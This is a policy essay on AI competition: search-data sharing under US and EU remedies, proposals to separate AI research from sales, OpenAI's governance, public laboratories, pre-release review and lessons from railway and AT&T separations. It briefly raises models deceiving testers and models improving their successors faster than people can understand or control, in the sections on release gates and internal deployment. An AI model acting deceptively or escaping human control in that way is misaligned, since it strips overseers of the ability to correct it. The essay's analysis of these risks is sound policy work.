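The table compares a large search engine with 10 billion searches a year and a small one with 100 million. These numbers are invented.

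| How common the query is | Times the large engine sees it | Typical error | Times the small engine sees it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 searches | 10 million | 0.02 points | 100,000 | 0.16 points |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 100 | 5 points |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 16 points | About once in ten years | No useful estimate |

Both companies have enough data on common queries, but the small company has to guess on rare ones. Real search engines also learn from similar queries, and language models should make this easier because they can match differently worded questions that mean the same thing. The gap is therefore likely to be smaller than the one in the table, and it may be shrinking.

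The evidence is weaker for foundation models. Meyers and Bourreau (2025) concluded in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* that several barriers facing new developers were lower than competition authorities had feared. Many developers now start from a large open model, which saves them the cost of building one. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, but its findings are consistent with the chatbot market, where ChatGPT took the lead without a search engine. Meyers and Bourreau still think that a few datasets could become chokepoints, including a person's history with a service.

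Even in search, a competitor may not need Google's data forever. The search company Brave began to rely entirely on its own index within about two years, and potential competitors told the court that five years of help would be enough for them to become independent. This evidence supports temporary sharing of search data, but not a general duty to share everything that goes into a model.

### Four possible rules

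A ban on exclusive licences would stop a developer from paying a publisher not to sell the same archive to anyone else. A regulator could enforce it by reading contracts. But the ban wouldn't affect search records or conversations, because their owners don't need a licence to keep them exclusive. A developer could get around the ban by buying the publisher, or by paying to receive new material a year before everyone else. The law could cover both methods, but a publisher that asks other developers for an absurd price would be harder to regulate.

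Compulsory sharing covers data that a company collects through its own service. But someone has to decide what the company must share, with whom, how often and at what price, and the company can obey the rule while making the data useless. Google's first offer to share search data in Europe removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission, and excluded chatbots that provide search. A small search engine can't learn about the removed queries on its own. Competitors showed no meaningful interest in the offer.

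Portability means that a service must transfer a user's data to another service when the user asks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right of this kind over personal data they have provided. Portability would let someone who had used ChatGPT for two years switch to Claude without explaining everything again, but it would help developers much less with training. If 2% of a chatbot's 100 million users transferred their histories, the new developer would get 2 million histories, from people who may not be typical. The old service could also make the transfer slow or leave out what it had inferred about the user.

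The last option is to bar a company from using data gathered in one business to train models in another. Under this rule, Google could not train Gemini on search records, and Meta could not train Llama on Instagram posts. Of the four rules, this is the closest to structural separation because, for data, it treats the two businesses as though they had different owners. It creates no extra copies of anyone's searches, but competitors don't get the data, so they benefit only because the leading company's models get worse.

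Such a bar would also be hard to enforce. Google could train a small model on search records and then use that model's outputs to train Gemini, so the regulator would have to trace data through several generations of models. Google could also argue that Gemini is part of search, which is already partly true because a version of Gemini writes the AI Overviews.

### What Google must share

The American terms in the table come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) and Judge Mehta's explanation of it. The European terms come mainly from the Commission's account of its decision of 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the conduct of the largest online platforms.

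| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A list of the pages in Google's index, and the user data behind two groups of search models, GLUE and RankEmbed | Queries, the results people saw and clicked, and each result's position on the page |
| Frequency | At least two releases of user data | Regular access to records at least seven days old, for up to five years per recipient |
| Price | Marginal cost | The extra cost of sharing, plus a limited return on capital |
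| Recipients | Companies with a plan to compete in search or search advertising, adequate security and no national security risk | Search engines and chatbots with search that have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years in that market or, if newly founded, over €50 million in capital |
| Training AI models | Apparently allowed, if it improves a competing search engine or chatbot | Not allowed for general-purpose models |

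The American index data has limited value to competitors because they still have to copy the pages themselves from the web. For each page, they get the address, the dates when Google first saw it and last visited it, a spam score and a note on the type of device. KGI fears that the court cut back the government's proposals so far that the sharing may have little effect. The order also lets Google keep its ranking methods and finished language models secret.

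The user data could go out of date quickly. If Google made two releases three years apart, a competitor would learn a lot from them about how people phrase their questions but little about last week's news. The court can require more releases after consulting the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee that helps enforce the order. Tech Policy Press' *Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* points out that the American order still covers much less query data than the European decision.

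The two systems differ most on AI training. The American licence lets recipients use the data to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product, and Judge Mehta said this included improving their algorithms. But he barred competitors from training language models on the search results that Google must sell them under another part of the order.

In Europe, a chatbot developer may use the data to find better web pages for its answers but not to train its general-purpose model. That restriction applies only to recipients of the data, so the decision doesn't itself stop Google from training Gemini on the original records, though other EU law may. The decision could therefore help competitors with search without removing any advantage Google has in training.

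### How far has the sharing gone?

The American system was still incomplete in August 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed on the 14th, shows that the two sides were working out whether the committee's staff could be forced to testify, who would pay if they were sued, and where they could work after leaving the committee. The report names eleven companies as competitors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DuckDuckGo, but it doesn't name any that had qualified for the data.

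A company that wants Google's data has to explain how it plans to compete, and one dispute was over Google's request that its outside lawyers see those plans automatically. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) denied the request in May. Google may see the information behind a decision on who qualifies only if it believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. Without a limit like this, a competitor might have to show Google its business plan to get the data.

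Europe has moved faster. *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google had published its eligibility rules and data samples by the start of September. Google has until January 2027 to finalise its price.

Under the pricing formula, Google divides its one-off costs by the number of companies that come forward early, and anyone who joins later pays the same share. If those costs are €6 million, six early applicants would pay €1 million each, but two would pay €3 million each, as would every company that joined later. Having few early applicants would therefore make the data more expensive for everyone, and Google could eventually collect more than it had spent.

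The price also depends on costs that Google reports itself. DuckDuckGo has asked who will check Google's figures on its costs and on the queries it filters out (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). Google must send its cost estimates to the Commission, but an outside audit would also be sensible, since Google has an interest in a high price. Recipients must themselves pass an independent audit before they receive any data and at least once a year afterwards.

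### Jayapal's rules on data

Jayapal's framework would limit the data that AI companies can use instead of making them share it. It would ban what she calls predatory commercial surveillance, so developers could not train models on records of everything people do online. This avoids the usual conflict between privacy and competition, because Google and Meta would lose an advantage without having to send people's searches to other companies.

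Much depends on how the law defines surveillance. A search engine has to process a query to answer it, but it doesn't have to keep the query for years and train a model on it. The law would also have to deal with existing models. If Google could keep a version of Gemini that had learned from such data, a ban on future use would protect its lead over newcomers.

AI companies would also need authorisation to use copyrighted works, trade secrets or personal likenesses, according to Broadband Breakfast. This would protect writers and artists, but it could make exclusive control worse, because developers would depend more on licences and the richest could afford the most. A framework with this rule would therefore have more need to ban exclusive licences.

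The framework would also take back what Jayapal calls the big technology companies' "ill-gotten gains from their monopoly data" and, as Swenson describes, pay the money directly to all Americans. Broadband Breakfast calls this a "Monopoly Data Tax". Each $10 billion collected would provide about $30 per person.

A levy like this wouldn't give competitors any data, since the company would pay and keep its records. It might still reduce the reward for hoarding data, depending on how the government calculated it. A tax on revenue is simple, but companies could pass part of it on to advertisers. A tax on the profits that come from exclusive data would target that reward more directly, but someone would have to separate those profits from what Google earns through good engineering or a familiar brand. Regular payments could also give voters a reason to want the monopoly to continue.

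### Privacy and security

Search records can identify people even after their names are removed. Someone who looks up their own street, their employer and a rare illness is easy to identify if those searches stay together. The European decision therefore requires Google to remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times, and to separate each person's searches from one another. Google must also delete very long queries and queries with rare terms, such as full names or bank account numbers.

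It then has to generalise the remaining details until at least 1,000 users share the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, that group will have at least 29,000 members. Recipients have to keep the data in a closed environment and may not combine it with other data or try to identify anyone.

Deleting rare terms also makes the data less useful, because competitors need the most help with unusual searches. The filter is less damaging than Google's first proposal because it looks for rare words. A query such as "running shoes for flat feet in winter" could stay in the dataset even if it is unique, because all its words are common.

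In the American case, the plaintiffs must choose the safeguards in consultation with the Technical Committee, and Google then has up to six months to build them. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts as the country's main privacy regulator, thought the Justice Department's proposal had adequate protections, according to Reuters' *FTC backs DOJ proposal Google in search antitrust case* (2025), but the court later changed that proposal. Law360's *Google Case Judge Weighs Rivals' Data Needs Against Privacy* (2025) reported that Evans, a privacy expert, testified that safeguards could give "very strong assurances" but did not recommend any in particular. Judge Mehta expects the data to contain highly sensitive information about individuals even with safeguards.

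Sharing also creates more targets for hackers. Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, testified that a start-up is usually too small to attract them but would become a target once it held Google's data, according to the news report *Doj google antitrust trial search chief privacy*. Google has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound. If ten companies each had a 1% chance of a breach every year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach in five years would be

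1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

The harm from a breach would depend on how well Google had anonymised the data. This is a good reason to limit the number of recipients and make them delete old records. The American licence also forbids recipients to sell or pass on the data without permission from the committee or the court. Google had asked for a ban on resale, and the judge largely agreed, because a company that only wanted to sell the data would not add competition in search.

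### Copyright and the incentive to produce data

A sharing rule can't give competitors rights that the company sharing the data doesn't have. If OpenAI licenses a newspaper's archive, a duty to pass it on would take the newspaper's property, not OpenAI's. The American order avoids this problem by requiring the sharing of page addresses instead of text, and it states that its data-sharing terms do not transfer other people's intellectual property.

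Compulsory sharing might also discourage companies from collecting data. Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned more broadly in *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures* (2026) that the draft European rules would harm consumers and discourage innovation in search. The risk seems small for queries and clicks, because Google gets them as a by-product of running a search engine and would want them for its own use anyway.

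Experience with patents is mildly encouraging. Tech Policy Press cites research that found 12% more innovation after AT&T had to license its patents, compared with similar patents it did not have to license. But patents are already public and don't contain private information such as people's medical questions, so the result may not carry over to search data.

The incentive from exclusive licensing matters more for archives that someone has to pay to create. Suppose a company would spend $30 million on a collection of expert solutions to engineering problems. One developer offers $50 million for exclusive use, and without exclusivity, three developers would pay $20 million each. A ban on exclusive licences does no harm here, because the company earns $60 million instead of $50 million. But if only two developers were interested, at $10 million each, the company would lose $10 million under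 the ban and wouldn't create the collection.

A time limit on exclusive access might work better than a complete ban. The developer could have sole use of the collection for a year, after which the company could sell it to others. The developer would pay less than $50 million for one year, but the company would cover its costs if the developer paid at least $10 million and the two later buyers paid $10 million each.

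## What would it mean to separate AI research from commercial use?

Separating research from commercial use is the least developed of the three ideas. Ramzanali has drafted a bill on cloud ownership, and authorities in America and Europe have written detailed rules for search data. But nobody appears to have drafted a law that would divide AI laboratories from the companies that sell their models. People who like the idea may also have quite different things in mind:

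- The laboratory that trains a model and the company that sells it have different owners.
- One company does both, but runs its research division at arm's length.
- A public or multinational laboratory trains the models and licenses them to companies.
- A developer may train what it likes, but may not sell a model until a regulator has approved it.

Structural separation in the strict sense would require AI research and commercial use to have different owners. Requiring approval before sale would leave ownership unchanged, and it is the version the US government has come closest to adopting.

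### From experiment to product

The developer of a frontier model usually starts with experiments on small models to learn what is worth trying at full size. It then does one very large training run, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Further training on selected examples, called fine-tuning, makes the raw model useful, and testers look for faults. Employees may already be using the model in their own work by then. Finally, the developer sells access through an application or an API, and can use customers' conversations to help train the next model.

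Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run, change and sell the model, so a separation rule has to settle who holds the weights.

| Version | Where the rule applies | Who pays for training | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different owners | When the laboratory hands over a model or sells access to it | The laboratory, from licence fees, grants or donations | The laboratory, unless it licenses copies |
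| Separate divisions | When the research division releases a model to the product division | The parent company, from sales and investment | The parent company |
| Public laboratory | When the laboratory licenses a model to companies | Member governments | The laboratory, unless it licenses copies or publishes them |
| Approval before sale | Just before the first sale | The developer, from sales and investment | The developer |

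### Different owners

Under this version, OpenAI's researchers would work for one company and ChatGPT would belong to another. The AI Now Institute's option of keeping foundation model companies out of other AI markets would come close to this, although those companies could presumably still sell access to their models.

The effect of separation depends largely on whether the laboratory may charge for its work. If it may, it still has a commercial reason to release models quickly, because product companies will pay more for a model that is ahead of the competition. Otherwise, someone else has to pay for training. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028, excluding salaries. If the laboratory received a hypothetical 20% of a product company's sales, those sales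 would have to reach $33 billion to pay for one such run.

The boundary is also hard to draw around fine-tuning. A product company that receives a copy of the weights will want to adapt them for its customers, which is a kind of research. The product will be worse if the law forbids this, but if the law allows it, the company may gradually become a developer itself, with the advantage of owning its customers' conversations.

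### Separate divisions in one company

Functional separation avoids the funding problem because the parent company can still spend its sales revenue on training. The rule would cover who makes decisions. For example, the research division could decide when a model was ready. The rule could also bar the company from tying researchers' bonuses to sales. Financial regulators have required a similar separation between stock research and investment banking.

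A complete ban on contact between researchers and sales staff would do harm, because researchers need to hear from sales staff what goes wrong for customers. A rule could allow fault reports but bar the sharing of quarterly revenue targets, which researchers don't need, though a regulator would struggle to check informal conversations.

The parent also still sets the research budget. A research director who delays a profitable product by six months may get less compute the next year, and it would be very hard to prove that the delay was the reason.

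### PBOS: open code, private weights

A May 2026 contract template for universities that train models on a company's private data sets out what researchers may publish and what the company may keep. Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, call it PBOS, short for "Protect-the-Business / Open-Source-the-Science".

The template came out of one negotiation. In 2024 a university team wanted to build an AI negotiator from millions of real bargaining transcripts held by an online marketplace. Lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts over several months. An early draft would have given the company all results, software and methods, including the model's design and any paper about it. The researchers ended the deadlock by listing exactly what counted as "The Science".

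Under PBOS, the university owns the training code, the model's design, the tests and the untrained weights, and must publish them. Training on private data takes place on the company's computers, and the company exclusively owns the resulting weights. The university may use those weights to run evaluations and publish the results, but it may not distribute or sell the model. The company gets thirty days to check any paper for leaked data, and can ask for a delay of up to ninety days if something in it could be patented. It can't block publication by calling the science confidential.

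Bergemann and colleagues call their line the "pre/post-training boundary", which is a little confusing because AI developers use "pre-training" for the first large training run. Under PBOS, the line depends on whether the weights have been trained on the company's data. If a project fine-tunes a public model on private transcripts, the public model stays open and the fine-tuned version belongs to the company.

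PBOS works less well as a rule for frontier developers, a purpose it was not designed for. Its boundary protects trade secrets and does not depend on how dangerous a model is. A model trained only on public web text would count as open science, even if it had cost billions and could help someone build a weapon. A developer could avoid publishing a model's weights by adding a small private dataset at the start of training.

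Bergemann and colleagues argue that companies already follow the same norm with their own researchers. DeepMind published the method behind its Go-playing system AlphaGo in 2016 and OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in 2020, but both kept the weights private. They conclude that the science alone gives no competitive advantage, which seems doubtful for today's frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues note that the leading laboratories rely mainly on trade secrets and avoid revealing crucial technical information. They would have little reason to do so if the methods were worthless to competitors. A duty to publish those methods would therefore give the public more science, but developers would resist it much harder than the marketplace did.

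### Did OpenAI's mission survive?

OpenAI's history shows more about control by a charity than about separating research from sales, though it is the obvious case for testing whether a research mission can survive commercial funding. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its "research and deployment efforts", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The subsidiary was therefore meant to do research as well as sell products. The nonprofit controlled the business but was not a separate laboratory.

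Microsoft alone invested more than $13 billion in the subsidiary from 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, a total that presumably includes money promised but not yet paid. OpenAI capped investors' profits at first. It removed the caps in its October 2025 restructuring, and all shareholders now hold ordinary equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

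The business is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, so it must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

This power comes from a special "Class N" share rather than from the Foundation's 26% stake, as Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar for a coalition of critics. The share also gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term that the company's articles of incorporation don't define.

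On paper, the mission still has priority, but most of the people who are supposed to enforce it also run the business. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and seven of them also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the Group's board within a year. By comparison, the FCC's separate affiliates in the 1970s could not share a name with their parent.

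The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company's success. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing described by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If the Foundation held back a dangerous model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its equity. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, but this may not tell us much about its future spending, because it started the year with only $14 million.

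OpenAI sees this link as an advantage. In a post quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, argued that the charity would have more to spend as the company succeeded. Some observers compare the charity to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls pharmaceutical companies and funds much scientific research. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". But that doesn't help in the cases that matter here, where the two conflict.

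The Class N share would let the Foundation sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Bracy presents this as a risk for investors, but it is probably the structure's most useful feature for anyone who wants safety decisions to be independent of profit. A Foundation that had sold its shares and put the money elsewhere could delay a model without losing money, especially if its directors no longer sat on the company's board.

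Outside pressure to make money may grow. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public. It was then valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). OpenAI had not decided when to sell the shares, and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

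No court has settled whether OpenAI abandoned its original mission. Co-founder Elon Musk sued over this, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, DW reported. The verdict left his main arguments "largely unaddressed", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late*. California's attorney general had accepted the restructuring on condition that the Foundation keep operating as a genuine nonprofit, and Bracy reports that an investigation of OpenAI is still under way.

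The charity kept legal control despite commercial funding, but the limit on investors' profits did not last. Only a choice between its mission and a lot of money will show whether the Foundation's control matters in practice.

### A laboratory owned by several governments

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of about thirty that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, want mid-sized countries to build frontier models together. These "bridge powers", as the group calls them, have good researchers and some compute, but not enough to keep up with the United States and China alone.

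Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff to a partnership with a few central laboratories. The partnership would do the expensive general training. Companies in the member countries would get cheap, guaranteed access to the models, fine-tune them and build applications. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. The partnership would have no duty to pursue short-term profit or market share, so it could spend more on making models reliable.

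This would separate research from commercial use within the partnership, but the plan's main purpose is to reduce dependence on foreign AI. It would not stop OpenAI or Google from doing both research and commercial work. It also would not remove the pressure to release models early. The promised benefits for governments are more economic growth and stronger armed forces, and ministers who had paid billions for these would probably want them before the next election.

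Money is the main practical difficulty. The blueprint projects these costs:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading compute cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5bn | $3bn |
| 2026 | $1.1bn | $5.7bn |
| 2027 | $2.8bn | $10.8bn |
| 2028 | $6.6bn | $20.6bn |

The European Union's existing commitments of more than €20 billion would therefore buy roughly one leading cluster at 2028 prices. These estimates may be much too low. The blueprint mentions that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs of $5 to $10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the blueprint's own figure. Anthropic alone has since made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion over several years.

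In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1,079,000 for the United States. Five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each would narrow that gap if American companies kept selling Europe the chips. The paper concedes that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment, but expresses hope that better methods can make up for some of the difference.

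They are also optimistic about staffing. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who moved to California years ago and may want to stay there.

Experience with smaller public projects supports the argument for pooling. According to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), several governments have paid for models that work well in particular languages, but they spread limited money over so many efforts that none had enough compute for a frontier model.

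Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an American-led partnership that would go further towards separation. The United States and its allies would start with a joint pilot project, expand it gradually and eventually fold the remaining frontier projects into it. At that point, private companies could no longer train frontier models on their own. But companies would be partners in the project, so the separation would depend on what they were allowed to do with the results. The plan would also replace several competing developers with one.

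A public laboratory depends on continued political support. The US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, as Wallsten (2026) points out in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*. He instead proposes a small institute to study how to govern AI, with about fourteen scholars, a budget of $12 million a year, and an irrevocable endowment to keep funders from interfering. An endowment could work well for a group that needs offices and salaries, but a frontier laboratory costs hundreds of times as much.

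### Approval before sale

A regulator could also leave companies as they are and stop them from selling a model until it passes a review. Belfield calls this "release gate" regulation. Independent testers would examine the model, and the regulator would then decide whether it was safe enough to deploy.

The American government has already done something similar without a clear legal framework. In June 2026 it effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls this a de facto licensing scheme. The group also complains, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the government has not specified its criteria. Without knowing the criteria, developers can't prepare to meet them.

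Google has proposed a more predictable system, in which developers would submit models for review up to thirty days before release. Testers would look for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for selling in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

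Whether such a gate separates research from commercial use depends on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one framework in which a federal agency must evaluate each model but can't block it. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would have almost no effect. If developers instead had to wait for the agency to finish, they could lose months of sales because it had too few engineers.

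### Would separation make research better or safer?

The main argument for separation is that commercial pressure makes developers less careful. Anthropic had promised unconditionally not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards. According to Wallsten, it dropped that promise in February 2026, citing competitive pressure. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it was ahead of its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

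This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety promise, but weaker evidence for separation, because laboratories with no customers might still race one another for government money, researchers or prestige.

Separation could also produce more open science. A laboratory that doesn't sell products loses less by publishing its methods, which other researchers could then check. Publishing the weights of its most capable models raises a separate question, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

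The strongest objection to separation is that sales pay for research. One alternative is a much larger version of the endowment Wallsten suggests. If it paid out 4% a year, it would need $165 billion to fund one $6.6 billion training run annually. The OpenAI Foundation has almost exactly that much in assets, but nearly all of them are OpenAI shares and rights to more shares, so the money exists only because OpenAI sells products.

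Ordinary use also reveals faults that testers miss. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public holds 10 million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times daily, and somebody will probably report it. But if a model could help with a biological attack, waiting for customers to find the fault is far too dangerous. Releasing the model to a limited group first would give researchers some of the same information at less risk.

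One model often serves both research and commercial purposes. The same weights can help a customer write software and help a researcher design an experiment. A law separating research from commercial use has to regulate what people do with models, because inspecting a model won't show which purpose it serves.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

A rule about sales doesn't apply to a model that a developer uses only inside its own company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives examples of internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic made substantial use of versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before its release. A company could also keep a model to itself permanently.

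The most important internal use is AI research. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help develop the next ones. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. If a model writes the training code for its successor, the company makes money from that work when customers pay for the successor, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the original. The danger is that models might improve one another faster than people can understand or control the results.

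A sales rule could widen the gap between what a laboratory has and what everyone else knows about. Suppose an unreleased model makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory would then make as much progress during a 30-day review as it used to make in 45 days, and as much during a six-month delay as it used to make in nine months. It would also have more compute for research because it would not yet be serving the new model to customers.

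Existing law covers companies' internal use of their models unevenly. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from such use. According to Pistillo, it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers it. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which could include using it in their own offices. But it exempts systems that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. The research exemption would be a poor fit for a model that also helps the legal department, but it might cover one used only to build better models, which is the use people worry about most.

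In a paper on AI regulation, Koonin distinguishes regulating how people use AI from regulating the development of more capable systems. Requiring approval before sale regulates use, so a rule meant to cover internal research would have to apply earlier.

Belfield's plan includes two ways to do this. Developers would submit a risk assessment before a frontier training run, and regulators might eventually have to approve the run. Large data centres would report how their chips were being used, so that nobody could train a frontier model in secret. These checks would apply even to a model that the developer never intended to sell, but they wouldn't cover everything the developer did with it after training. To cover that later use, the rules would also have to require permission before the developer let the model work on its successor.

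Such a rule would restrict research directly, not just commerce, so the regulator would have to tell harmless experiments from risky ones. Researchers who study a model to find its faults should probably be exempt. But a developer might use the same model to run a safety experiment and to improve the next model's training code on the same day, and only the developer would know.

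## What happened when other industries were separated?

No government has yet split up an AI company, so the evidence on the effects of a split comes from older industries. American lawmakers and courts have tried to separate railways from coal mines, local telephone networks from equipment makers, oil refineries from petrol stations, and banking from the sale of shares and bonds. Studies of these cases vary a lot in quality, and most measure only one or two outcomes, usually prices or patents.

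Many of them use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares a group that the separation affected with a similar group that it did not:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

If prices rose by 5 cents at the affected petrol stations and by 3 cents at similar stations elsewhere, the estimated effect is 2 cents. The estimate is right only if prices in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody can check directly.

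### Railways that owned coal mines

The Hepburn Act of 1906 made it illegal for a railway to carry its own coal from one state to another. Several Pennsylvania railways owned mines and carried coal for competing ones, so they had the same conflict of interest as a cloud company that sells its own AI models.

In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court read the ban narrowly, as covering a railway's legal interest in the coal itself but not its shares in a company that owned the coal. A railway could therefore carry a separate mining company's coal even if it held every share in that company. The Court repeated this in *United States v. Lehigh Valley Railroad Company* (1911).

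The 1911 decision closed part of this gap by letting the government argue that a railway was running its mining company as one of its own departments. Officials predicted that railways would have to leave the coal business, according to a newspaper report headlined *Out of Coal Trade*.

The Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad tried another way to avoid the law. It set up a coal company with the same shareholders and officers, and sold its coal to that company after mining it but before transporting it, so that on paper the railroad no longer owned what it carried. The Supreme Court rejected this arrangement in *United States v. Delaware, Lackawanna & W. R. Co.* (1915), reversing a lower court's decision.

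It took nine years to establish that giving two companies different names did not separate them if they shared management. A similar loophole in an AI law would let Google move Gemini into a subsidiary and keep all the shares. Ramzanali's draft bill would prevent that through broad tests of control and a ban on shared staff. The Lackawanna case is a good reason to apply that ban at least to directors and senior managers.

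These decisions are useful to someone drafting a law, but they don't show whether independent mines did better or coal became cheaper.

### Free patents without a breakup

In 1956 the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, ran about 85% of local telephone facilities in the United States and made more than 90% of telephone equipment. Its local companies bought their equipment from the group's manufacturer, Western Electric. The government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the group. The Defense Department lobbied against this because it relied on Bell Labs, the group's research laboratory.

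The two sides settled in 1956, and AT&T kept all its businesses. In return, it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The patent requirement resembles a duty to share training data, since many companies can use the same invention or data at once. The limit on industries resembles Jayapal's plan to keep AI companies out of search, retail and banking.

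Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, estimated the effect on later inventions by counting patent citations, since a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other companies that were the same age, were in the same field and had been cited equally often before the lawsuit.

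The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954, after which the Bell patents received more. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent an average of about 0.135 times a year, compared with an estimated 0.115 otherwise. That is a 17% increase, or one extra citation a year for every 50 patents. If all 7,820 patents gained equally, they received about 940 extra citations over the six years.

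The increase came mostly from newcomers. Individual inventors and young, small companies cited Bell patents 32% more often, compared with 6% for everyone else. Four large companies that already had patent agreements with Bell, and so gained nothing from the settlement, did not cite its patents more. This suggests that the settlement caused the increase, because those four would probably have cited Bell more too if its fields had simply become more popular.

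The extra patents were worth up to $5.8 billion, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). The true value is probably lower, since such calculations assume that nobody would have made the new inventions without free access to Bell's. The 12% increase that Tech Policy Press cites probably comes from another version of the same research.

Almost all of the measured benefit was outside telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. The published version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), reports a lasting increase in innovation only in other industries. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that permission to use a patent was useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product".

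The contrast may be less sharp than it sounds. In the 2017 version, young and small inventors outside telecommunications gave each Bell patent 0.011 extra citations a year, compared with 0.003 from those inside. But those inside had cited Bell much less often to begin with, so both groups increased their citations by roughly a third, although the telecommunications estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Licensing probably did less good in Bell's own market than elsewhere, but it may still have done some good there.

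An order to share search data has the same weakness as the 1956 settlement. DuckDuckGo could use Google's records to improve its results, but it would still have to reach people whose phones use Google by default. But the American order also limits Google's exclusive contracts, so Google's competitors should find it easier to reach customers than Bell's did.

The ban on other industries didn't make Bell do noticeably less research. AT&T kept spending about 0.5% of its growing revenue on research, and Bell Labs grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. The lab shifted its work towards telecommunications, since Bell could no longer enter other businesses. Regulators set Bell's prices so that the company could earn a return on its spending. An AI developer confined to one business would have no such guarantee and might well cut its research.

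### The 1984 breakup of AT&T

The government sued again in 1974, and in 1984 the local telephone companies became independent of AT&T. They could now buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

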